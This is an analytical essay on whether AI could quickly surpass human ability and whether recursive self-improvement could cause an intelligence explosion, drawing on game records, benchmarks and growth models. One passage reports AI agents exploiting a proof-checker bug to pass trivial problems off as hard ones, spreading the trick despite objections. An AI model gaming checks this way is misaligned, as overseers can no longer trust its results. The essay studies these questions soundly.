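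Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects the reasoning. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look the same, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done. Someone building a car from scratch who has just reached two miles an hour may be two centuries away from a rocket car. Similarly, the cleverest people may have better-built copies of the same brain rather than a better design. The small difference between two brains would then show how hard it is to repair a finished design, not how hard it is to invent one.

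She adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living person's, yet AI became more capable than dead people long ago and did not then quickly surpass living people.

Grace's last reply is that much of the variation in human intelligence may come from harmful mutations, which keep appearing while natural selection keeps removing them. If so, people would differ in intelligence however hard it was to design a better brain. She grants that the human range would still be some evidence of how hard the design problem is if a typical mutation did about as much harm as an engineer's typical improvement did good.

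These replies remove a reason to expect a fast crossing but give no reason to expect a slow one. The analogy could favour a fast crossing, because today's AI may be a rocket car with a broken part. In the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. If one such fault holds back many abilities, fixing it could greatly improve a system all at once.

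### How long AI took to pass people at games

Past records are better evidence than the similarity of brains. AI Impacts (2020) collected dates for several tasks, and Grace (2015) gave a rough figure for backgammon.

| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner (1957) | better than anyone (2006) | 49 |
| Go | beginner (before 1987) | better than anyone (2017) | over 30 |
| Draughts | beginner | better than anyone | over 30 |
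| Backgammon | beginner | better than anyone | about 20 |
| StarCraft, a video game | beginner | strong professional | about 20 |
| Labelling photographs | untrained person | trained person | 3 |

The chess record is the most detailed. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program had a rating of about 800, a beginner's level. That figure is uncertain because it comes from a graph that cites no source. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, the highest rating any person had achieved by 2020. Deep Blue beat Kasparov nine years before Rybka reached that rating, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating.

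Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year while they were within the human range. From 2006 to July 2020 the top program's rating rose from 2,902 to 3,558, or about 47 points a year, so progress didn't slow down after programs passed the best human players. By the usual rating formula, the top program of 2020 would score about 98% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. This comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

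In Go, how quickly programs crossed the range of human ability depends on where one starts counting. They took about twenty years to go from losing to children who gave them a large head start to beating everyone, but only six months to go from never having won a professional game to being overwhelming champions. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace dates the end of the crossing to 2017. In May of that year AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, and by October a newer version beat the May version in 89 out of 100 games. On the chess rating scale, that would be a gain of about 360 points in five months.

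In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) takes the slow progress of narrow programs through the human range as a reason to expect general AI to cross it fairly slowly too. If many skills each pass through the range gradually and at different times, overall ability will probably also pass through gradually. But she adds that general AI might cross faster, because human thinking may improve much more with extra hardware than chess programs do. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of hardware. Brain sizes vary by about 10% around the average, so a brain twice the average size would be about seven standard deviations above it. Since brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence, that suggests an extra two standard deviations of intelligence, which might be worth 300 points at chess.

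Closing the 2,100-point gap between a beginner and Rybka would take 35 to 70 doublings at 30 to 60 points per doubling, or seven at 300 points. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, seven doublings would take about two years. Grace calls each of these correlations problematic, and a correlation among people with ordinary brains is weak evidence of how a brain twice the size would perform.

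### How fast general systems passed human scores

General AI systems have crossed much of the human range on written tests in the past few years. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, placed AI models and groups of people on one scale, built mostly from technical and scientific benchmarks. The best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will match the best human performers around October 2027.

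The scale puts average people at 0.55, experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53, so top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average people. The human range is fairly wide on this measure, and AI would take about five years to cross it, a tenth of the time it took in chess.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Most of the human groups have only two to four scores each. The researchers also left out 8 of 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests and puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, average people ranked above experts. Some of the gap between groups also reflects specialised knowledge more than thinking. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, specialists scored 70 to 81%, while people with doctorates in other fields scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Language models have an advantage on tests that depend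 so heavily on specialised knowledge.

AI's performance is less even outside such tests. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) agree in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that AI passed expert scores on many well-specified tasks between 2023 and 2026. But they find that people keep decisive advantages in solving genuinely new problems, working reliably on long tasks and learning from few examples.

Tests can also make progress appear to level off. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that AI now takes only months to saturate tests that their designers expected to last for years. A model that already scores 98% on a test can gain at most two more points, however much it improves.

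### The abstraction barrier

AI could reach human level quickly and still stop there if it can only reuse what people have worked out. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. A language model learns from text in which people have already turned experience into concepts such as force or inflation. It recombines these concepts very well, but Lerchner thinks it can't find fundamentally new ones, because that takes a being that experiences the physical world and connects it with symbols.

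Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a thought experiment in which a developer trains a modern model on as much text as usual, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They suggest that today's models do so well on tests because the tests cover knowledge that people have already defined and can verify. If so, AI might move beyond human reasoning more slowly than it has approached it.

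*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a related argument about the origin of quantum theory. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction draws a rule from many cases. Max Planck's 1900 proposal went beyond both. He assumed that energy is exchanged only in separate amounts, $E = h\nu$, where $h$ is a constant and $\nu$ is the frequency of the radiation. Nothing in classical mechanics suggested this. Scientists can patch a slightly wrong theory, but classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate without limit, and correcting that required a new starting assumption. The paper cites Zahavy's *LLMs Can't Jump*, which makes a similar case from Einstein's general relativity and attributes the models' inability to make such jumps to their lack of bodily experience.

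The thought experiment sets a standard that no individual meets. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, after thousands of people with telescopes and laboratories had worked for more than two centuries. A brilliant scholar locked in a library in 1680 would presumably have failed too. A model that failed in the same way could therefore still be human-level, and it might lack observations rather than the ability to form concepts. Planck's case is also weak evidence that a body is necessary, because he worked from mathematics and from measurements that other people had written down.

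If AI lacks observations, developers can connect it to instruments and let it run experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that this would tie progress to the speed of chemical reactions and heavy machinery. That would slow AI down, but human scientists have to wait for the same experiments. Even if the barrier did cap each AI at roughly the human level, a large group of them might still far exceed that level.

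Researchers have begun to build models of the kind in the thought experiment. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion weights and was trained on English books and newspapers from before 1905, so its training text includes Planck's early work but not special relativity. Later knowledge can slip into the training text, for example through a modern preface to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for this with questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cut-off suggest a leak, provided the model can also recall events from before it.

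These models can't yet settle the question. GPT-1905 learned from about 40 billion tokens, some 900 times fewer than Qwen3-8B, and its description reports no scientific discovery. If such a small model failed to find relativity, it might simply have been too weak. If a larger one succeeded, its developers would first have to rule out that later text had leaked into its training data.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches the question mathematically, defining a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data. If the data gave no reason to favour unseen truths over the far more numerous unseen falsehoods, a learning method could make discoveries only by luck. The paper therefore assumes a frontier of conjectures that the data makes more plausible than noise but does not settle. A model that generates statements from this frontier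 produces errors along with discoveries, and the paper derives a limit on the ratio between them.

How much that limit matters depends on whether a test that is easy to run can pick out the discoveries, just as repeated attempts at a problem help little if nobody can recognise the right answer.

### Judging work better than one's own

The lack of such a test, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem, is the other main reason to expect a plateau. Developers improve a model by rewarding its better outputs, so someone or something has to recognise which outputs are better. Suppose engineers compare pairs of bridge designs and the training program rewards the one they prefer. While the model is worse than the engineers, they can spot its mistakes. Once it is better, they may see no difference between a good design and an excellent one, or may prefer whichever looks more impressive.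 Training then either stops improving the designs or teaches the model to make them look impressive.

Progress needn't level off suddenly at the human level. Judges who pick the better design only 55% of the time still give a faint signal. If their errors are independent, they would need about 180 times as many comparisons to produce the same confidence as judges who are right 90% of the time. But if a persuasive model misleads judges so often that they are right less than half the time, more comparisons would increase confidence in the worse design.

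People can also judge results instead of reasoning. A patient can tell that a headache has gone without understanding the drug, and a chess player can tell that a program is stronger by losing to it. Genewein and colleagues suggest measuring AI by its contribution to goals such as scientific progress, although the feedback would be slow and noisy. They also suggest having AI write and mark new tests.

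Automatic marking can fail when the system being tested looks for loopholes. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. If a developer had trained the agents on the checker's results, they would have got better at exploiting the bug rather than at mathematics.

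### Systems that surpassed their teachers

A system that learns from people can sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players up to a certain rating. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

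The improvement depended on how the model chose its moves. A setting called temperature controls this. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts that people would. Its results are then the average of the results of the $k$ players it imitates, and an average can't exceed the best of them:

$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \leq \max_i R_i.$$

At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which works like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while the rest split evenly among three different mistakes. The model then plays the best move every time, although most players get it wrong. If the other 60% all make the same mistake, the model plays that mistake every time.

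The method therefore needs players whose errors vary. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data. The method also can't find a good move that none of the players would consider. It usefully filters out human mistakes, but a rating of 1,500 is average for a club player and far below the best people.

Self-play goes further, as when AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The rules of the game decided who had won, so nobody had to understand its moves to reward them. Its opponent improved as it did, so the test never became too easy. The method relied on rules that a computer could apply perfectly and on the ability to play millions of games quickly, and few other activities offer both.

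Training on problems with checkable answers extends the idea to language models. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Whoever sets the problem needs to know how to check the answer but not how to find it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. The model has to succeed occasionally, because if every attempt fails, training has nothing to reinforce.

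This also offers a way around the limited supply of human text, which developers are using up faster than people add to it. Genewein and colleagues think simulations and carefully improved AI output could replace much of the human text.

The evidence so far suggests that progress depends heavily on how easily answers can be checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers had focused and where programs can easily check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. AI could therefore move well past human ability in some fields while levelling off near it in others.

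### Research mathematics in 2026

The strongest case that AI has surpassed the people it learned from is now in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, some more thoroughly verified than others.

| Result | Evidence | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time | Published by OpenAI | No outside confirmation reported |
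| Hundreds of manuscripts from one batch of runs | Published by OpenAI, many with Lean proofs | Lean can check the formal proofs, but OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors |
| Refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve | Separate attempts with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Only candidates |
| Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speedups | A formal proof in Lean | Lean can check the steps, but experts must confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture |

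Genewein and colleagues name no independent mathematicians who have confirmed any of these results. The Lean proofs come closest to independent verification because anyone can rerun the checker, which works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication from 2025 is even easier to confirm, since a reader can multiply out the formula.

If even a few of the larger claims hold up, models trained on human mathematics have answered questions that human mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. That would be strong evidence against a ceiling at the level of the best people in this field. It would be weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because people posed the questions and supplied most of the concepts. A model that invented an area of mathematics that people found worth studying would be a better counterexample.

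### Room above the best experts

AI could also level off near human ability if there is little left to gain beyond it. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) examines this possibility using research on human expertise. He treats expertise as the ability to see quickly what a situation requires, which experts acquire by building mental representations through practice.

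Sotala gives the example of a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement that nobody knew about. He had noticed that this fire didn't match the ones he knew, but he couldn't explain why. With more time, he might have worked out the cause by imagining how such a fire could have developed. Sotala thinks AI could improve on people both at recognising patterns and at simulating what might happen. An AI could, for instance, learn from the records of far more fires than anyone attends in a career.

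Practice only helps if people find out how well they did. Sotala cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and test pilots perform well, while parole officers, stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts perform badly. In some fields with poor feedback, experienced people do hardly better than beginners. The best experts in these fields may be far from the limit of possible performance, but an AI would need better feedback than they get to surpass them. A system trained on thousands of parole decisions would still not learn how prisoners who were denied parole would have behaved if released.

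Other fields may have little room because the outcomes themselves are unpredictable. Sotala describes an argument by Monica Anderson and by Lawrence that intelligence brings diminishing returns in a complex world, since looking further ahead takes exponentially more effort. Weather is the standard example. If a small error $\varepsilon$ in the measurements doubles every $d$ days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $E$, the forecast lasts

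$$d \log_2 \frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

days. With a doubling time of two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

Chance can also make a large difference in skill almost invisible. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster will say 70% and score 0.21 on average, while a person who says 60% will score 0.22. Even a superintelligence could improve on that person's average score by only 0.01.

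Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that this doesn't mean people are near them. How close people are probably varies by field. Chess programs are now rated hundreds of points above the best human player, while there may be little room to get better at predicting a close election. An AI can also sometimes avoid the need for a forecast, as a grower does by building a greenhouse instead of predicting the frost.

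There is no obvious reason why evolution would have taken human intelligence to the limit of what is useful. AI Impacts notes that brains had to run on little energy and fit through the birth canal, and neither constraint applies to a data centre. Even where people do a task about as well as it can be done, a machine may be able to do it faster or more cheaply.

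## Whether recursive improvement would carry AI past the human level

If a machine could be more intelligent than the smartest people, someone would still have to work out how to build it. The argument from recursive improvement is that a human-level AI could help with that research, even if it had no other advantage over people.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good described recursive improvement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

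His machine is already far above the human level when the loop begins, so the argument doesn't explain how AI would pass that level. "Unquestionably" is also too strong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if something other than intelligence delays the work.

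In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers covered the missing stretch with three premises:

- There will be AI at the human level.
- Soon afterwards, there will be AI that is more intelligent than any person.
- Soon after that, there will be AI as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse.

By "soon" he meant within decades, unless something such as a disaster or a ban stopped the work.

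The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers thought they would probably use a method they could extend to produce greater intelligence, but not every method can be extended. Parents have always produced human-level intelligence without learning how to produce anything greater, and a laboratory that copied a human brain one cell at a time might not learn how either. Language models look easier to extend, since developers have repeatedly improved them by adding computation and data.

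For the third premise, Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that each machine could be more intelligent than the last without any of them being much more intelligent than the first. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

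The philosopher David Thorstad challenged the same premise in 2024. He argued that the acceleration would have to last through many generations, even as good ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks appear. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call it a strong assumption that hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level reached, would be sustained. They add that friction in finite systems usually bends the curve into an S long before it becomes vertical.

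These objections are reasons to expect a limit to the improvement, but not to expect that limit at the human level. If McDermott's shrinking series starts with a machine as intelligent as people, it ends with one a fifth more intelligent.

### Solomonoff's ten thousand machines

Recursive improvement can also start with an AI that is no better than a human researcher, if there are enough copies or they work fast enough. A field with a few thousand leading researchers would change a great deal if it gained a hundred thousand more of the same ability.

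In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) forecast how machines could speed up progress in computing. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost about $10 million at the time and that the price would halve every four years, so after forty years 10,000 such machines would cost $100 million. He estimated that computer science relied on several thousand creative scientists and engineers at most, so 10,000 machines of ordinary human ability would roughly match them. With twice as many researchers, he reasoned, the price of computing would halve every two years instead of four.

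Let $c$ be the size of the research community, including machines, with 1 as its human size. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ the rate of spending on new machines. His two equations are

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{4}\, c.$$

As machine researchers make computing cheaper, the same budget buys more of them. If the budget would buy the equivalent of a tenth of the human research community each year at the starting price, the size of the community, $c$, goes to infinity after about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 21.5 years, and with ten times as much it takes 4.6. Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He instead estimated that the community would reach a hundred times the human size within those 11 years.

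The weak part is the second equation, in which a team of fixed size halves the price of computing every four years indefinitely. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip designers kept up the pace by hiring. A fixed team of machines would have slowed down, and the growing team in Solomonoff's equations would have had to grow faster than the difficulty did.

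### A model with research that gets harder

Most recent models of the loop add this difficulty and look at software instead of chips, because a laboratory can change its software without building a factory. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given ability. If $A$ doubles, a developer can train an equally able model with half the computation, or run about twice as many copies on the same chips. With research effort $E$, the growth rate of software is

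$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k\,E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

The economist Charles Jones devised the equation in 1995 for technology in general. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers add. Economists usually set it at 1 or below, because people working on the same problem duplicate one another's efforts. Solomonoff expected the opposite for machines, because he thought the parts of one large mind would communicate far better than separate scientists do. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly research gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

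While people do the research, $E$ grows only as fast as laboratories hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, the number of artificial researchers grows with $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

$$A^{\lambda - \beta}.$$

Progress then accelerates only if $r = \lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. Over the long run, $r$ is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If $r = 1.2$, doubling research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software, which more than doubles the effort available for the next round.

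When $\beta = 1$, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before if $r = 1.2$, and 23% longer than the one before if $r = 0.7$.

| $r$ | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.9 years | 30 years | 273 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At $r = 1.2$, the successive doublings take $12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + \dots$ months, an infinite series that sums to about 93 months. The model therefore reaches infinity in less than eight years.

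AI could pass people even if $r$ is below 1. At $r = 0.7$, software becomes 32 times as efficient in about eight years, so AI that started level with people would very probably be ahead of them by then. Much of the debate is about whether $r$ exceeds 1, which determines whether that lead would grow at an increasing or a decreasing rate.

The table also leaves out the jump in research effort when AI automates research, which could matter more than $r$ does. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by 100, then at $\lambda = 0.7$ progress would at first be 25 times as fast. The first doubling would take about two weeks and the first ten would take 14 or 15 months, even though $r$ is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. This assumes that a hundred times as many researchers could all find useful work on the same chips, which is doubtful.

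### Why no real process reaches infinity

AI developers work in rounds rather than continuously. They train a model, use it in their research, and then train the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of a round its generation time. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. The rounds would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. If the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would all be over within two years. But rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would continue forever, because that series has no finite sum.

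In the example with $r = 1.2$, the eleventh doubling takes three months. Suppose that nobody can train a new model in less than three months, and that each new model brings one doubling. After that, every doubling takes three months. By month 93, when the equation reaches infinity, software has doubled only 17 times, but it is about 130,000 times as efficient as at the start, so the transition is still fast.

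Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of improvement must take. A model may need only seconds to rewrite the program that feeds it instructions, but a fixed model can gain only so much from better instructions. Training a new model takes months, and designing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He expects growth to speed up while AI takes over the research, continue at a fast but steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

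Recursive improvement might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible neural network may be far from the best possible use of the same chips, and training data may lack knowledge that people never write down. Ord also warns against taking comfort in the idea that growth would not become infinite. If automation only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

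### Estimates of r

Past progress gives an estimate of $r$ if software has improved at a steady rate. For the growth rate in Jones's equation to stay constant, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty, so that $\lambda$ times the growth of effort equals $\beta$ times the growth of software. It follows that

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of software}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

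Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has tripled each year. The number of staff at leading developers has grown two to three times a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3 times. For software they use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability also falls to a third each year, which makes $r$ equal to 1, exactly on the threshold. They list several other estimates of software progress, and these would give very different answers:

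| Improvement in software per year | What the estimate covers | $r$ if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | first stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | first stage of training, leading models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | first stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | all of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | all of development | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too, because headcounts include people who do no research and developers don't publish how much they spend on each part of the work.

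Other attempts to estimate $r$ have also failed to establish whether it is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and got wide ranges that included 1. They consider a software explosion hard to rule out, but find serious problems with the data on both effort and results. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more confident that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips.

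Better data on the past might not settle the question, because all these estimates come from years in which people did the research and had more chips every year. Ord adds that the returns over one stretch of progress can't show whether growth will eventually become explosive, because stronger returns in another stretch can make up for weaker ones. A measured $r$ of 1.2 would be some evidence of an explosion, but $r$ could fall to 0.8 after the next few doublings.

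### Experiments that need chips

The step from $A$ to $E$ in the model assumes that research effort consists only of thinking, but AI research also needs experiments, which require chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that never reached a public product.

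Economists often take an input's share of spending as a rough measure of how much the output depends on it. If salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, as another estimate has it, then on the simplest formula a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would raise research effort by a factor of

$$100^{1/3} \approx 4.6.$$

Doubling the number of researchers would count as only a third of a doubling of effort, so $r$ would have to exceed 3 for the loop to accelerate. None of the estimates in the table is close to 3.

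Eth and Davidson acknowledge that computation-heavy experiments and months of training could slow the loop, but they see ways around both. Better software has reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs. If each doubling of $A$ also halves the computation an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments for twice as many researchers, and the threshold for $r$ returns to 1. This works as long as results from small experiments hold for large models. If developers have to test their ideas on models as large as the newest ones, the experiments grow with the models and the saving disappears.

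In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far these developers substitute thinking and computation for each other in research when their relative prices change. The two looked like good substitutes in a simple version of the model, but like complements, each of little use without the other, when the model accounted for the growing size of leading experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

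A further difficulty is that some software improvements work only at large scale. The figures of 1.5 and 2.5 times a year for small and leading models suggest as much. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $C$ is ability and $T$ is the computation used for training. With $T$ fixed at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing at all. A million brilliant researchers with a fixed stock of chips could fill a library with methods that nobody had the computation to use.

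### More chips

Hardware won't stay fixed. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, and these make AI better still. Robots might eventually help build the factories. This wider feedback loop can accelerate even if the software loop alone would slow down.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated both loops together with figures based on recent trends. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, their model reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change this, provided that AI took over further tasks quickly enough. They call the simulation simple. Its infinite growth, like that in Solomonoff's model, is not a literal forecast. The useful result is that, once software research was fully automated, the model needed little automation elsewhere to reach a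 singularity.

The wider loop is slower because it requires building power stations, data centres and chip factories. People can also stop it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether the loop sustained itself in 2026

AI already does part of the research, so one can ask how strong the feedback loop is now. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) traces the many terms used since Good. METR (2026) notes that "recursive self-improvement" covers anything from slight feedback to full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same.

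The Epoch Capabilities Index, used here to measure ability, combines results from many tests into one score. Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With $r$ at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, so each point must raise effort by roughly 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later Anthropic survey, staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software raises research effort by only about 48%, so each round of improvement is weaker than the last. The staff would have needed a nearly twelvefold gain to reach the threshold.

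The result depends heavily on $r$. If software improves tenfold a year, $r$ is about 2.1, and the loop can sustain itself if each doubling of software adds 39% to research effort. The reported 48% would then be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions and faster engineers still have to share the same chips. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With a twofold gain, each doubling of software would add only 22% to research effort, which is too little even at the higher value of $r$. The loop therefore probably wasn't sustaining itself over this period, although it has been getting stronger, and the average since early 2025 may understate its strength by autumn 2026. METR, in its note on the paper, says that a substantial acceleration remains possible.

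The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. If the number is above the threshold of 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is 0.56, which is what 9% per point implies with $r$ at 1, a gain of 10% leads to a further 5.6%, then 3.1%, and so on, for a total of about 23%, more than double the original gain. AI can therefore improve rapidly below the threshold, and can remain just above it for some time before anyone notices a change of pace.

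### What developers report about AI research

Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how its staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to company figures reported by Cunningham and colleagues, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a weak measure of research, since an agent can write a long program to test a bad idea. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions with its researchers' at points in real projects. The 2025 models made the better decision half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

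Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of how well models do AI research give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. The test problems also differ from those that come up when a company trains a real model.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the figure, don't know how large the share is, but they think OpenAI probably still spends little on this compared with what it spends on researchers and experiments.

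Willison reproduces a company chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise at the end began when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. At $150 an hour, $600 would pay for four hours of an engineer's time, but the agents' output might be worth more or less than the company spends on them.

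METR ran one of the few tests in which an outside organisation compared AI with human researchers on a real AI development task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions.

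That is evidence against a strong loop in the spring of 2026, at least without people. But the test is hard, because the volunteers had already set 78 records and used up the easy improvements. People found it hard too, and most of their hours went to ideas that didn't work.

### Better at AI research, but not at everything

Even a self-sustaining loop might not carry AI past people at every kind of work, because the loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common assumption that superintelligence across all fields would arrive shortly after AI automates its own research. He points out that the industry has moved from general intelligence towards the narrower target of coding and AI research.

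In their model, Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help with AI research from those that matter to the rest of the economy, so the first kind can accelerate while the second doesn't. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. Programs can check whether new code makes training faster, but they can't score how well someone raises a child or runs a ministry.

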